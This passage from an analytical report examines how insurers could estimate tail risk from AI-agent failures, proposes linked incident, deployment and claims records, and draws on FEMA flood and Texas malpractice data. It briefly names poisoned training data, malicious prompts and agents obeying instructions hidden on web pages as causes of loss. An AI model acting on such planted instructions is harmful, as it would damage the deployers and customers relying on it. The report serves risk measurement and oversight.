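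The same rule applies to years. Three years without a $10 billion AI loss are compatible with an average of one such loss a year, since at that rate three years would pass without one about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a rate above one loss every 500 years with the same confidence, we would need 1,500 years without one.

The true rate may be anywhere below the limit, and the limit does not measure how large the first failure would be. More importantly, the rule holds only if the trials are independent and alike. Suppose that 3,000 firms run the same model for a year and none suffers a disaster. The rule would put the upper limit on the risk at one in 1,000 per firm per year. But if the danger is a fault in the model that would hit all the firms at once, the year amounts to a single trial, for which the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 95 per cent.

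### How a shared fault changes the tail

A simple portfolio shows why insurers worry so much about accumulation. An insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. In one version, the failures are independent. In the other, a fault in a shared model has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of hitting every firm, and in all other years each firm has an independent chance of failure of about 0.5 per cent. Both versions have the same overall risk for each firm, 1 per cent a year, and the same average loss for the insurer, $10 million a year.

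| | Independent failures | Shared fault possible |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Average in a year without a shared fault | $10 million | $5 million |
| Standard deviation | $3 million | $70 million |
| Chance of a $1 billion year | practically zero | 1 in 200 |

The second portfolio looks safer in almost every year. A ten-year record has a 95 per cent chance of containing no shared fault. An actuary who relied on a record without one would estimate the average loss at half its true value and see no sign of the $1 billion year.

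Adding customers doesn't solve the problem. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for the variance of the average loss per customer as the number of customers grows. If q is the chance of a shared fault, the variance approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss with the fault − average loss without it)²

and never falls below it. In this portfolio that leaves a standard deviation of about $70,000 per firm, whether the insurer has a thousand customers or a million. With independent failures it would shrink towards zero.

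People disagree about how strongly AI failures are correlated. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the failures of agents on one base model as almost perfectly correlated. It concludes that a firm should get no credit for diversification across them and should add up their bad outcomes as if they all happened together. This is prudent for a defect in the model itself but seems too strong for everyday errors. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways, depending on their instructions, safeguards and data. They add that most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and that providers run several families of models. A backup helps when a provider goes offline but helps less when a model keeps running and its wrong answers go unnoticed.

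Many losses can also share a cause outside the AI model. Trout and colleagues list three cloud companies with about 60 per cent of the market, popular agent software, attacks that spread from one agent to another, and court rulings. One appeal decision could raise the cost of thousands of existing claims. They judge that the accumulation of losses from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect this to change quickly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covers losses accumulating across many insurers from one model provider's failure.

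### Different causes and changing systems

A trend fitted to ordinary losses predicts large losses only if both arise in the same way, and a biological attack made easier by AI would arise differently.

Suppose that, alongside the 20 ordinary losses a year in the earlier example, there is a separate 1-in-100-year danger of a loss above $50 billion. A five-year record would miss it 95 per cent of the time. The analyst would then expect a loss that large once in 2,500 years, when the true figure for both sources combined is once in 96 years. More data on ordinary losses would narrow the margin of error around the analyst's estimate without correcting it.

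Henderson and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out every cyber loss, however large, that struck only one company, because they expect the worst catastrophes to have many victims. Someone analyzing AI losses could do the same by fitting the tail only to failures that hit several firms. That fit would probably be a better guide to an insurer's $600 million catastrophe than a fit to all AI losses.

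Growth in AI use also makes it harder to predict a catastrophe from past losses. A 1-in-500-year event has about a 2 per cent chance of happening in the next decade if the rate stays constant. If AI use doubled every year and the risk per use stayed the same, the chance over ten years would be 87 per cent. Use can't double indefinitely, but the index in the AIUC report grew 19-fold in two years.

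The systems change too. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so five years of losses would span 15 doublings at that pace. An analyst who uses only the most recent year has 20 losses instead of 100, and the 95 per cent range for the $10 billion loss widens to between once in 9 years and once in 28,000 years.

Trout and colleagues also see signs that the tail is getting heavier. They contrast the Air Canada case with a 2025 suit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says that false claims in Google's AI search cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. But a growing maximum is weak evidence of a heavier tail. If a is 1, the largest of 1,000 losses is typically ten times the largest of 100, even if the distribution hasn't changed. Their better argument is that agents can now do more damage,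 because firms let them move money, change databases and run code, and that reliability has improved more slowly than capability.

### Near misses and event trees

Near misses can supply evidence where the record has no disasters. Engineers organize such evidence in an *event tree*, which starts with a fault and splits at each safeguard according to whether it works. The chance of the worst outcome is the chance of the first fault multiplied by the chance that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

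A hypothetical record lists 1,000 faulty model updates that could have misdirected payments at thousands of firms. The providers' own tests caught 900. Customers' checks caught 80 of the remaining 100, and the providers withdrew the last 20 before the losses spread. A list of catastrophes would include none of these updates, but this record of near misses shows that the providers' tests missed 10 per cent of the faulty updates and the customers' checks missed 20 per cent of those that reached them.

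The last safeguard never failed, but it faced only 20 faults. By the rule of three its failure rate could be as high as 3/20, or 15 per cent, and the upper limit for the whole chain is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.003

per faulty update. Applying the rule directly to 1,000 updates without a catastrophe also gives 0.003, so splitting the chain into steps has gained nothing so far. The benefit comes when someone can test the weak step separately. If the providers rehearse an emergency withdrawal 200 times and fail twice, the last figure becomes 1 per cent and the estimate falls to one catastrophe in 5,000 faulty updates.

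This calculation gives too low an estimate if the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose customers check payments with software built on the same model that makes the payments. The check may then miss the same errors the provider missed. If it missed all of them, the estimate would be five times too low. Analysts can also overlook a path. For example, an event tree for payment errors would have no branch for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

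Near misses can become less common while the risk of catastrophe grows. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes systems as moving between normal operation, partial failure and major failure. Perrier points out that replacing an ordinary component with AI could reduce partial failures, which are the near misses here, but introduce a direct jump from normal operation to major failure.

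### Pricing agents without claims

Insurers have to price AI risk before they have a history of claims, and several recent papers propose ways to do so. One is to use what Perrier calls "lookalike distributions", which are figures borrowed from another technology. For a warehouse robot run by AI, he would start from the record of conventional robots and add a small chance of an extreme loss, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. He would revise the figures as real data arrived, but until then experts would have to judge how large the added tail should be.

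Xu and colleagues combine several substitutes. They take failure rates from published benchmarks and use 31 public cases to set the scale of losses. They compare their loss categories with 10,037 incidents in a public security database to see whether the categories are complete. Fixed rules then turn the log of an agent's actions into an expected loss that depends on the customer and the task. An expert accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels unchanged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the labeling rules but not the dollar amounts.

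In Xu and colleagues' simulated market, pricing from the logs cut the average error per task from $17,700 to $569. Some of this gain was built in, because they generated the logs from each agent's true chance of failure with a little noise added. The results also depend heavily on the chosen settings. In one worked case, an agent repairs some code and changes a live database, with $29,200 at stake. The modelled chance of failure is 22 per cent, and the premium is $12,324, or 42 per cent of the possible loss. Xu and colleagues say their results can be used to rank pricing methods but not as actual rates.

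In the simulation, pricing individual tasks accurately did not keep the insurer solvent. At the highest setting tested, a charge for the worst losses raised the share of cases in which premiums covered claims and costs from 4.5 to 79.8 per cent, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates a market in which AI agents play firms that choose among insurance quotes. It multiplies losses on a set of test tasks by 3.35 to get a firm's losses, and it multiplies part of the price by 2.56 to allow for the tail. Its sensitivity tests vary the first multiplier from 3.00 to 3.70, about 10 per cent either way. That range may be enough to compare market designs, but it is far smaller than the 40-fold uncertainty about a $10 billion loss in the earlier example, even though that example had 100 recorded losses.

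Trout and colleagues would rely more on testing the customer's own system. Performance evaluations would estimate how often it fails in normal use, and red teaming, in which experts attack the system, would show how badly it can fail. Unlike past claims, these tests examine the system that is running now. There is some precedent in nuclear power, where insurers estimated accidents accurately partly because they employed engineers and inspected plants.

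Testing also has limits. By the rule of three, even thousands of test runs without a failure are consistent with many failures at commercial volumes. Trout and colleagues also say red teaming bounds the largest losses, but the worst failure testers find sets only a minimum, since a real attacker may find a worse one. Nor can testing one customer's agent show how many other firms would fail at the same time. To assess that risk, Trout and colleagues want insurers to map which models and cloud services their customers share, and to estimate the losses from hypothetical catastrophes.

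## What would each record need to contain?

Insurers can't tell which models their customers share unless someone records which model each customer runs. A public record that supported estimates of large losses would need a table of deployments showing the model each customer runs, a table of incidents describing the harm, and a table of claims showing what the insurer paid. The tables would also need common codes so that outsiders could match rows across them. The tables below use the distributor's misdirected payments as an example, with invented codes, dates and policy terms.

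### The incident table

Each row covers one incident at one deployer. The ten payments the clerk stopped would go in a second row, marked as a near miss.

| Field | The distributor's entry | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Incident and event codes | I-31, event E-7 | Total loss from one shared cause |
| First and last occurrence | 19–30 April 2026 | Incidents per month |
| Discovery | 30 April | How long faults run unnoticed |
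| Report | 5 May | How many recent incidents are still missing |
| System and model version | Payment agent 3.2, model M, build of 19 April | Failure rate of each version |
| Autonomy and permissions | Sends payments without approval | Loss size by what an agent may do |
| Safeguards in force | Clerk checks some payments | Failure rate with and without each safeguard |
| Cause and confidence | Update misreads one invoice style, high | Share of losses that start in the model |
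| Harm type | Financial loss | Frequency and severity by kind of harm |
| Loss, with range | At first $0–$600,000, finally $200,000 | Severity and its margin of error |
| Near miss | No (second row: yes, $150,000 at stake) | Frequency of faults that did no harm |
| What stopped the harm | Nothing (second row: clerk) | Chance that each safeguard works |

The model version must include a date because a product's name can stay the same while its behavior changes. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found the model sycophantic, as Trout and colleagues recount. If records gave only the product's name, analysts couldn't separate failures during that week from those before and after it.

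Permissions matter because the same action can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial one, as Xu and colleagues point out. They scored agents' actions on five features and found that their ranking of risks worsened most when they left out irreversibility. Their formula multiplies the other features by irreversibility, which partly explains this result. A regulator could still sensibly start by asking whether an agent can send money or delete data without a person's approval.

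The cause is the hardest field to fill in. An entry such as "the chatbot hallucinated" explains little, since the same false output can come from poisoned training data, a malicious prompt or badly written instructions. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the inputs on the model alone to see whether the fault is in the model or the customer's software. This test may fail if the agent followed instructions hidden on a web page that has since changed. The form should therefore include a field for the reporter's confidence and accept "unknown" as a cause.

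Near misses would probably make up most of the table. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. Analysts need to know what stopped the harm in each case, because harm avoided by luck is no evidence that a safeguard works. The distributor's clerk stopped 10 of 50 misdirected payments, and an analyst could use that 20 per cent rate in an event tree.

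### The deployment table

Each row covers one deployer, one model version and one period, whether or not anything went wrong. The distributor needs two rows for April because the provider updated the model on the 19th, and this is the second.

| Field | The distributor's entry | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer code and sector | D-12, wholesale trade | Failure rate by sector |
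| Period | 19–30 April 2026 | Change in the rate over time |
| Tasks or hours run | 8,000 payments | The denominator of every rate |
| System and model version | Payment agent 3.2, model M, build of 19 April | Failure rate of each version |
| Permissions and safeguards | Sends payments without approval, clerk checks some | Rates for comparable deployments |
| Provider, backup and cloud company | Provider P, no backup, cloud company C | How many firms one fault could hit |

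Over the whole month the distributor's failure rate was two per thousand. With separate rows for each version, an analyst can see that there were no wrong payments among the 12,000 before the update. For the new build the rate was

40 ÷ 8,000 = 5 per thousand

Now suppose that four other firms made 32,000 payments with the same build over the same days and had no errors, because none of their suppliers used the troublesome invoice style. The rate for the build across all five firms is

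40 ÷ (8,000 + 32,000) = 1 per thousand

and the average loss is $5 per payment. A database that collected deployment data only from firms with incidents would overstate the rate fivefold.

The provider field is for measuring accumulation. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depend on the same model providers, cloud companies, software tools or data sources. Each record also needs a separate code for the agent software, because one flaw in that software can affect many agents. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customers' data.

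Model providers already see much of this information. Trout and colleagues want them to share it with insurers, and the same data could go into a public table. But it wouldn't cover models that firms run on their own machines or show whether a clerk checks the payments.

### The claims table

The claims table needs each policy's terms as well as the amounts, because the terms determine how much of a loss the insurer sees.

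| Field | The distributor's entry | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, incident and event codes | C-88, I-31, E-7 | Share of AI losses that lead to claims |
| Policy period | January–December 2026 | Claims per policy per year |
| Deductible | $50,000 | Size of the losses that never appear |
| Limit | $1 million | Which payments understate the loss |
| Coverage and exclusions | Crime policy, no AI exclusion | Share of losses that insurance covers |
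| Date of claim | 12 May 2026 | How late claims arrive |
| Amounts reserved and paid | $150,000 reserved in June, paid in September | Insured severity, and how estimates change |
| Defence costs | None | Cost of disputes, apart from the harm |
| Status | Paid and closed | Losses that insurers refused or have yet to settle |

In Xu and colleagues' model, an insurance payment starts from the formula

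payment = min(max(loss − deductible, 0), limit)

In words, the insurer pays the part of the loss above the deductible, but never more than the limit. Under the distributor's policy, four losses of very different sizes would produce these payments:

| True loss | Payment | What the payment reveals |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $0 | Nothing, and the firm may not even claim |
| $200,000 | $150,000 | The loss was $200,000 |
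| $3 million | $1 million | The loss was at least $1.05 million |
| $60 million | $1 million | The loss was at least $1.05 million |

The losses total $63.2 million and the payments $2.15 million, about 3 per cent of the losses. Statisticians call a loss *censored* if they know only that it exceeded a certain amount. Censoring matters most for the tail. In the earlier example, 20 losses a year exceed $1 million and the tail index is 1. If policy terms hide the part of any loss above $5 million, about 20 of every 100 losses will reach that ceiling. An analyst who records them as exactly $5 million will get a tail index of about 1.25 and expect a loss of $10 billion or more once in 5,000 years, when the true figure is once in 500.

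The standard correction is to divide the number of uncapped losses, 80, by the sum of logarithms for all 100 losses, which brings the estimate back to about 1. This works only if the record shows which payments reached the limit. The record also needs a separate field for defence costs, because some liability policies pay lawyers out of the limit, so a payment of $1 million may include much less than $1 million for the harm itself.

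Refused claims may be the most informative about accumulation. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers. An insurer that took this advice would refuse the claims that are evidence of a shared fault. If the table listed only paid claims, accumulation would then look rarer than it is.

### Why recent years look safe

Claims also arrive late. Trout and colleagues say that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and standards. In an invented market with a constant risk, each year's failures eventually lead to 100 claims. Forty arrive in the same year, 35 in the next and 25 in the year after that. At the end of 2028 the record looks like this:

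| Year of failure | Claims so far | Claims in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 75 | 100 |
| 2028 | 40 | 100 |

The middle column alone gives the false impression that the risk fell by 60 per cent in two years. Actuaries correct for this by dividing each count by the share of claims that usually arrive by that stage. For 2028 that gives 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. This requires the record to give the dates of both the failure and the claim. The record should also preserve earlier versions of each entry, so that outsiders can see how reserves and payments changed.

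The correction uses past claims to estimate how quickly new ones will arrive, but there are almost none for AI agents, and Xu and colleagues say that histories of closed claims do not yet exist. If only 25 per cent of claims arrived in the first year, the true total for 2028 would be 160, and the corrected figure of 100 would still be far too low. Trout and colleagues expect AI losses to surface faster than those from toxic chemicals because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months. That seems plausible for software faults, but frequent rebuilding won't speed up lawsuits.

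Delay probably also affects AIUC's ratio of incidents to use. Some of the lawsuits filed in 2025 must concern failures from earlier years, when people used AI much less. Dividing those lawsuits by 2025 use makes the systems look safer than they were.

### The codes that link the tables

An outsider can't calculate a failure rate for a model unless the incident and deployment tables identify its version in the same way. The provider code allows the outsider to add up the use of all versions from one company. The event code shows which losses had the same cause. If three deployers lost $200,000, $90,000 and $310,000 to the same faulty update, the event code would let the outsider count one event that cost $600,000 instead of three smaller, apparently unrelated losses.

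A deployer can't assign the event code alone, because it doesn't know who else had the same problem. The agency that receives the reports would have to assign it, with help from the provider. The agency should also keep the individual rows, so that insurers, courts and statisticians can apply their own counting rules.

The incident code also prevents double counting. The distributor, its bank and the model provider might all report the same payments. Wei and Heim describe how this works for reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which reach the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) through one main system and at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent that someone else had also submitted. An agency that could not match such reports would either count some collisions twice or throw away the extra details.

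### How published lists compare

Trout and colleagues propose nine items for an incident database: a summary, the type of system, the stage of deployment, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the parties involved, the root causes, forensic data such as logs, and metadata such as dates and location. They call the list preliminary and leave a full template to a later paper. Neither the AIUC report nor Wei and Heim's paper contains a list that covers all three tables.

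Wei and Heim describe how to design a reporting system. They don't specify what its forms should contain, and they deliberately leave out operational details. Their seven dimensions are the system's goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The type of incident and its closeness to harm could become fields in a record with little change.

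| Information | Trout and colleagues | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|
| Model and product version | In the incident list | Not specified |
| Dates | Start and end of the incident | Not specified |
| Type of harm | Ten types, such as bodily injury | Safety, rights or security |
| Near misses | Wanted, but not in the list | One of four stages from hazard to harm |
| Size of loss | In the incident list | Not specified |
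| Permissions and safeguards | In questions for insurance applicants | Not specified |
| Amount of use | In the pricing formula | Not specified |
| Policy terms and claims | Market totals for regulators | Not specified |

The AIUC report includes most of the deployment table, but only in its chapters on how insurers should select customers and set premiums. Insurers would therefore keep the data in private files, with no link to the incident database. The report's incident list also omits the dates when incidents were discovered and reported, so nobody could use it to correct for delays in discovery and reporting.

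Wei and Heim distinguish four stages: a dangerous capability, the same capability in a setting where it could do harm, a near miss, and actual harm. These stages are more precise than a yes-or-no flag for near misses. Wei and Heim acknowledge that their three types of incident can overlap, so a form should allow more than one type. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face was a safety incident for OpenAI, whose models harmed an outside company, and a security incident for Hugging Face.

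### The burden on reporters

These tables have 27 fields between them, and a small distributor would find the incident form a burden during a payments crisis. Wei and Heim suggest phased reports for severe incidents, in which the deployer would send a short notice soon after discovery and add the cause and the final loss later. The distributor's first notice might contain only the dates, the model version, the type of harm and a loss range of $0 to $600,000.

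Full logs of an agent's actions would be a much heavier demand, and summaries may be nearly as useful for measuring risk. Xu and colleagues tested several ways of ranking 5,000 coding-agent logs by danger, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that used the full sequence of actions scored 0.676, and one that used only the set of tools scored 0.658. The result covers only coding tasks, but it suggests that a deployment table could list the tools an agent uses, with full logs reserved for investigations of serious incidents.

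People also disagree about whether all industries should use the same form. Reviewers of the AIUC report warned that a form detailed enough to be useful in every industry would overburden the companies that deploy AI. Many industries already have their own reporting systems, so the report favors a general AI reporting system that records broad categories of agent failure and leaves out industry-specific details.

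This compromise would make it easy to compare causes across industries but hard to calculate rates, because it leaves out the denominator. The denominator would be payments for a bank, for example, and clinical decisions for a hospital. Separate forms for each industry would solve that problem but make the data hard to combine. Wei and Heim cite American cybersecurity, where this has happened because 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

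A short common form with an added page for each industry would largely avoid both problems. Every reporter would give the codes, dates, model version, permissions, harm and loss in the same way, and the added page would define the unit of use. Trout and colleagues also favor a modular format. MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for reporting problems with medical products, already has different forms for different reporters.

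Reporters would also need only one place to send the form. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each one to the responsible agency. A similar office for AI could accept the distributor's report once and forward it to any financial regulator that needed it.

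## What happened when governments published insurance claims?

The United States already publishes similar tables for floods. Anyone can download a file with a row for each claim under the federal flood insurance program, and a separate file of the policies in force. Texas and the federal government have also published malpractice claims against doctors, which resemble AI losses more closely because the parties often dispute who was at fault. Researchers have used these records to correct mistaken beliefs about losses, but there is little evidence that publishing them attracted new insurers.

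### The flood release of June 2019

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) in 1968, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it. Private companies sell and service many of the policies, but the government bears the losses. For decades, FEMA published only totals by county, state or year, and researchers who wanted more detail had to go through a complicated request procedure.

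On 11 June 2019, FEMA published individual claims and policies. FEMA (2019) said the release would make the program more transparent and simplify requests for data, and hoped it would reduce the number of uninsured homes. David Maurstad, a senior FEMA official, predicted that the data would help private flood insurers grow by showing them where past claims had occurred.

Descriptions of the release give different totals, but these are compatible, since FEMA gave only minimums and the files keep growing. FEMA announced "more than two million" claims and more than 47 million policy records. Anna Weber, an analyst at the environmental group NRDC, put the number of claims at about 2.4 million in *FEMA Puts New Data on the Map for Policymakers* (2020). *The FIMA NFIP's Redacted Policies and Redacted Claims Datasets* (Dombrowski, Ratnadiwakara and Slawson, 2021) gives 2.5 million claims and roughly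 50 million policy records. By September 2026, FEMA's catalogue listed 2,724,656 claims and 74,349,525 policy records.

The sources also give different start dates for the claims, 1978 in FEMA's announcement but 1970 in its catalogue and in Dombrowski and colleagues. The file presumably contains some claims from before 1978 that FEMA doesn't regard as a complete history.

The policy total is easy to misread because every annual renewal is a separate record. The program insured about 5 million properties, so ten years of renewals would produce about 50 million records. These separate records make the file a good source of exposure data, because an outsider can count the policies in force in an area on any date since 2009 and divide the claims by that number.

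The same calculation fails for years before 2009. FEMA kept all the claims from those years but discarded most of the policy records, and it can't recover them. According to the NFIP's answers to common questions, the surviving policy records are almost entirely those of customers who also made a claim. Suppose that a town had 1,000 policies and 20 claims in 1995, and that FEMA kept the 20 policies with claims and five others. The surviving records would give a claim rate of 80 per cent, when the true rate was 2 per cent.

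### What one row contains

One record published by FEMA describes a one-story family home in New Jersey that a storm flooded in December 1992. The storm caused $7,744 in damage to the building and $7,476 in damage to its contents. FEMA's flood insurance program paid $7,243.04 for the building and $3,000 for the contents. The record also includes the storm's name, the flood zone, the year of construction and the amount of coverage.

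An outsider can't reproduce these payments from the other fields. According to the codes in FEMA's *FIMA NFIP Redacted Claims*, the building's deductible was $1,000, yet the payment is only about $501 less than the damage. The program paid only $3,000 for contents, which the $8,800 policy limit doesn't explain. The NFIP warns that its system rejects critical errors but lets some minor ones through, and that older records often contain placeholder values. This record shows why a published claim needs to include both the loss and the payment, though one odd record can't be used to judge the average quality of 2.7 million.

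For almost four years after its release, FEMA's public file lacked several of the fields that an analyst needs to correct for deductibles and to group claims by event. According to FEMA's change log, the agency added the amount of damage, the building's value, the deductible, the water depth, the name of the flood and the reasons for non-payment only in May 2023.

Location was the most sensitive part of the release. FEMA removed names and addresses but left the ZIP code and the census tract, an area that usually has about 4,000 residents. It also cut latitude and longitude to one decimal place. A tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 kilometres, so a map of the claims shows them bunched at points that may be uninhabited. FEMA withholds the name of the private company that handled each claim to protect that company's competitive position.

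These choices have changed since 2019. FEMA suspended access to both files in August 2021, without giving a reason in its log, and restored them a month later with city names removed. The names were still missing in 2026. But in 2023 FEMA added the census block group, which is a smaller area than a tract.

### Claims that nobody could link

Critics welcomed the release but objected that nobody could tell which claims came from the same building. NRDC's *FEMA Flood Data* gives the example of a Pennsylvania census tract with more than 2,000 households and 143 claims. The claims could come from many homes that flooded once each or from a single cul-de-sac that flooded repeatedly.

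The two cases imply very different risks. If 2,000 homes were equally exposed for 40 years, the rate would be

143 ÷ (2,000 × 40) ≈ 0.0018

or about one claim per home every 560 years. If 15 homes made all the claims, each of them would have flooded about once every four years. An insurer would want to charge those 15 owners more than a hundred times as much as the average for the tract, and a town would want to raise or buy out their houses.

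FEMA has partly fixed this problem. In February 2024 it added a separate file of buildings with multiple claims, which shows whether each building is still insured and whether anyone has reduced its flood risk. That September, NRDC used federal data of this kind to publish a map of more than 250,000 such properties, nearly a fifth of them in Louisiana, according to Biz New Orleans' *New Data Dashboard Highlights Over 250,000 Repetitive Flood Loss Properties Nationwide*. FEMA's catalogue listed 240,651 in 2026 and warned that poor address records can make its counts differ from others.

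The new file doesn't give exact locations, and outsiders still can't match a claim to the policy it was made under. FEMA says the Privacy Act limits what it can release. Under federal law, even someone about to buy a house can't get its claims history from the program without consent, although they can ask for it once they own the house.

### What researchers did with the claims

Early users of the release mostly described the program. *Flood Insurance in the US* (Bradt and Kousky, 2020) reported initial findings that losses were "spiky", that claims were rising in both number and value, and that coastal risk dominated the program. Dombrowski and colleagues showed how to combine the policy data with census and house-price data to study why people buy flood insurance. They identified 44 usable variables in the policy file and 37 in the claims file, and published code for working with them.

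*Learning Inter-Annual Flood Loss Risk Models From Historical Flood Insurance Claims* (Salas, Saha and Ravela, 2022) compared three machine-learning methods for predicting losses from the flood claims, with a closer analysis of 11 counties that had many claims. A method based on decision trees worked best. Adding rainfall estimates improved its predictions, and correcting for bias brought the distribution of predicted losses closer to the real one. This kind of work depends on a second public dataset about the hazard itself. For AI, the equivalent of rainfall might be the amount of use or the date of a model update.

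The most surprising results concern how flood damage varies with water depth. Flood models estimate losses with *depth-damage functions*, curves that give the share of a building's value lost at each depth of water. In these curves, damage usually rises steadily with depth. Wing, Pinter and colleagues tested them against more than 2 million NFIP claims in *New insights into US flood vulnerability revealed from flood insurance big data*.

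*Patterns in US flood vulnerability revealed from flood insurance "big data"* (2020), a conference summary of the work, reports that most buildings lost either less than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of their value. Deeper water mainly increased the share of near-total losses. If half the houses at some depth lose 5 per cent of their value and the other half lose 95 per cent, a curve of average loss by depth would correctly show 50 per cent, although no house loses close to that. An insurer with a few houses on one street would badly misjudge its chance of a very large loss if it used only the average.

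Wing and colleagues also found that houses worth more than $250,000 rarely lost over 20 per cent of their value, even in more than a metre of water. They concluded that existing estimates of US flood risk may be much too high. However, $250,000 is also the most the program will pay for damage to a single-family house. If adjusters recorded damage above that amount less carefully, expensive houses would appear less damaged than they were.

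This study used claims that FEMA supplied directly to the researchers, not the public file, which did not include water depth until 2023. Confidential access for selected researchers can therefore produce important results, sometimes years before the public data would allow them. But other people can't readily check those results until the same fields are public.

### The tail of flood losses

Flood claims can also be used to test the methods for estimating extreme losses that insurers would like to use on AI. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) analyses about 48 years of building payouts in Texas and Florida. It adds up each state's payouts by day, converts them to 2025 dollars, and fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest values in successive blocks of time.

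The main result is a shape parameter, ξ, which for heavy-tailed losses is the reciprocal of the tail index a. The estimates are about 1.56 for Texas and 1.24 for Florida, so

a ≈ 1/1.56 ≈ 0.64 in Texas
a ≈ 1/1.24 ≈ 0.81 in Florida

A day ten times as costly is therefore only about four times as rare in Texas and six times as rare in Florida. Florida's tail exponent is within the range of 0.7 to 0.85 implied by the study of cyber events, and Texas has a slightly heavier tail. Both exponents are below 1, so the fitted distributions have infinite means. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (2025) also concludes that the NFIP losses it tested have infinite means.

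The tail appears because one storm floods thousands of houses at once. The program pays at most $250,000 for the structure of a single house, so an analyst who fitted a distribution to individual claims would find a firm ceiling and might conclude that very large losses were impossible. The same would happen with AI claims under policies with low limits, unless analysts first grouped the claims by event.

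A tail this heavy also undermines the usual argument for spreading risk. Suppose that n independent regions share their losses equally and each has a Pareto tail. For a very high level x, the average exceeds x mainly when one region alone loses more than nx. The chance of this is proportional to

n × (nx)^(−a) = n^(1−a) × x^(−a)

If a is 2, pooling losses across ten regions cuts the chance of an extreme average loss to a tenth of what it would be for one region alone. If a is 0.64, as in Texas, pooling makes an extreme average about 2.3 times as likely. Losses have an upper limit in practice, because a program can't pay more than the total insurance it has sold, and pooling helps again once losses approach that limit. But for losses well below it, an insurer could add new regions and become more exposed to a very bad year.

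Days with extreme payouts also come in clusters, which *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* estimates last about 3.2 days. Ninety such days would be about 28 separate floods, and an analyst who treated the days as independent would report a margin of error only slightly more than half as large as it should be. An AI fault that lasts a week would cause the same problem in a daily record of AI losses.

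### Did private flood insurance grow?

Maurstad's prediction remains untested. There seems to be no study that isolates the effect of the release on private flood insurance. Such a study would be difficult because FEMA released the data for the whole country on one day, so there is no state without the data to compare against.

Any of several other changes at about the same time could have helped private insurers more than the data did. A federal rule that required lenders to accept many private flood policies took effect on 1 July 2019, less than three weeks after the release. FEMA had also recently lifted its ban on partner companies selling their own competing flood policies, and in October 2021 it began to change its prices.

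A fall in the number of government policies would not settle the question either. The NFIP had 4.96 million policies in September 2021 and 4.54 million the following June, according to *FEMA Removes Data Showing Drop In Flood Insurance Policies*, a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Some of the customers who left may have moved to private insurers, and others may have gone without insurance. FEMA publishes estimates of the share of homes that the NFIP covers in each area, but it has no comparable figures for private policies. It also removed the policy counts from its website after E&E News reporters used them to reveal the decline. FEMA said it was correcting inaccuracies, but it did not dispute the decline.

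The coarse locations probably made the release less useful to insurers. Flood risk can differ greatly between two houses on the same street, and FEMA advises against using the data in commercial catastrophe models because the shortened coordinates put buildings in the wrong place. A bill introduced in February 2026 would let FEMA share more detailed records with private insurers under formal agreements (congress.wiki, *Flood History Information Act of 2026*, 2026), which suggests that some in Congress think insurers still lack the data they need. The public file is better suited to checking a published estimate for a region than to pricing insurance for one house.

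### Malpractice claims in Texas

Flood adjusters rarely have to decide who was at fault, but many AI claims will depend on whether the model provider, the deployer or the user caused the harm. Malpractice insurers have long handled similar disputes, and Texas has one of the best records of them. In 1988 its insurance department began collecting insurers' reports on *closed claims*, meaning claims that the parties had settled or a court had decided. Insurers filed a report on each claim that paid more than $10,000, with extra detail above $25,000. The department released the records without the names of doctors or patients.

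These records became important when malpractice premiums in Texas rose steeply around 2000. Many doctors and insurers blamed a surge in lawsuits and jury awards. In 2003 the legislature capped the damages patients could recover from doctors for pain and suffering at $250,000.

Black, Silver and colleagues (2005), in *Stability, Not Crisis*, looked for the surge in the closed claims. They counted payments above $25,000 in 1988 dollars, so that inflation would not push more claims over the threshold. Adjusted for population growth, the number of these large claims was roughly constant from 1991 to 2002, and the number of smaller ones fell. The average large payment rose by at most about half a per cent a year after inflation. The cost of defending a claim grew faster, at more than 4 per cent a year, but not by enough to explain the jump in premiums. Black and colleagues attributed the jump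 mainly to the insurance market itself.

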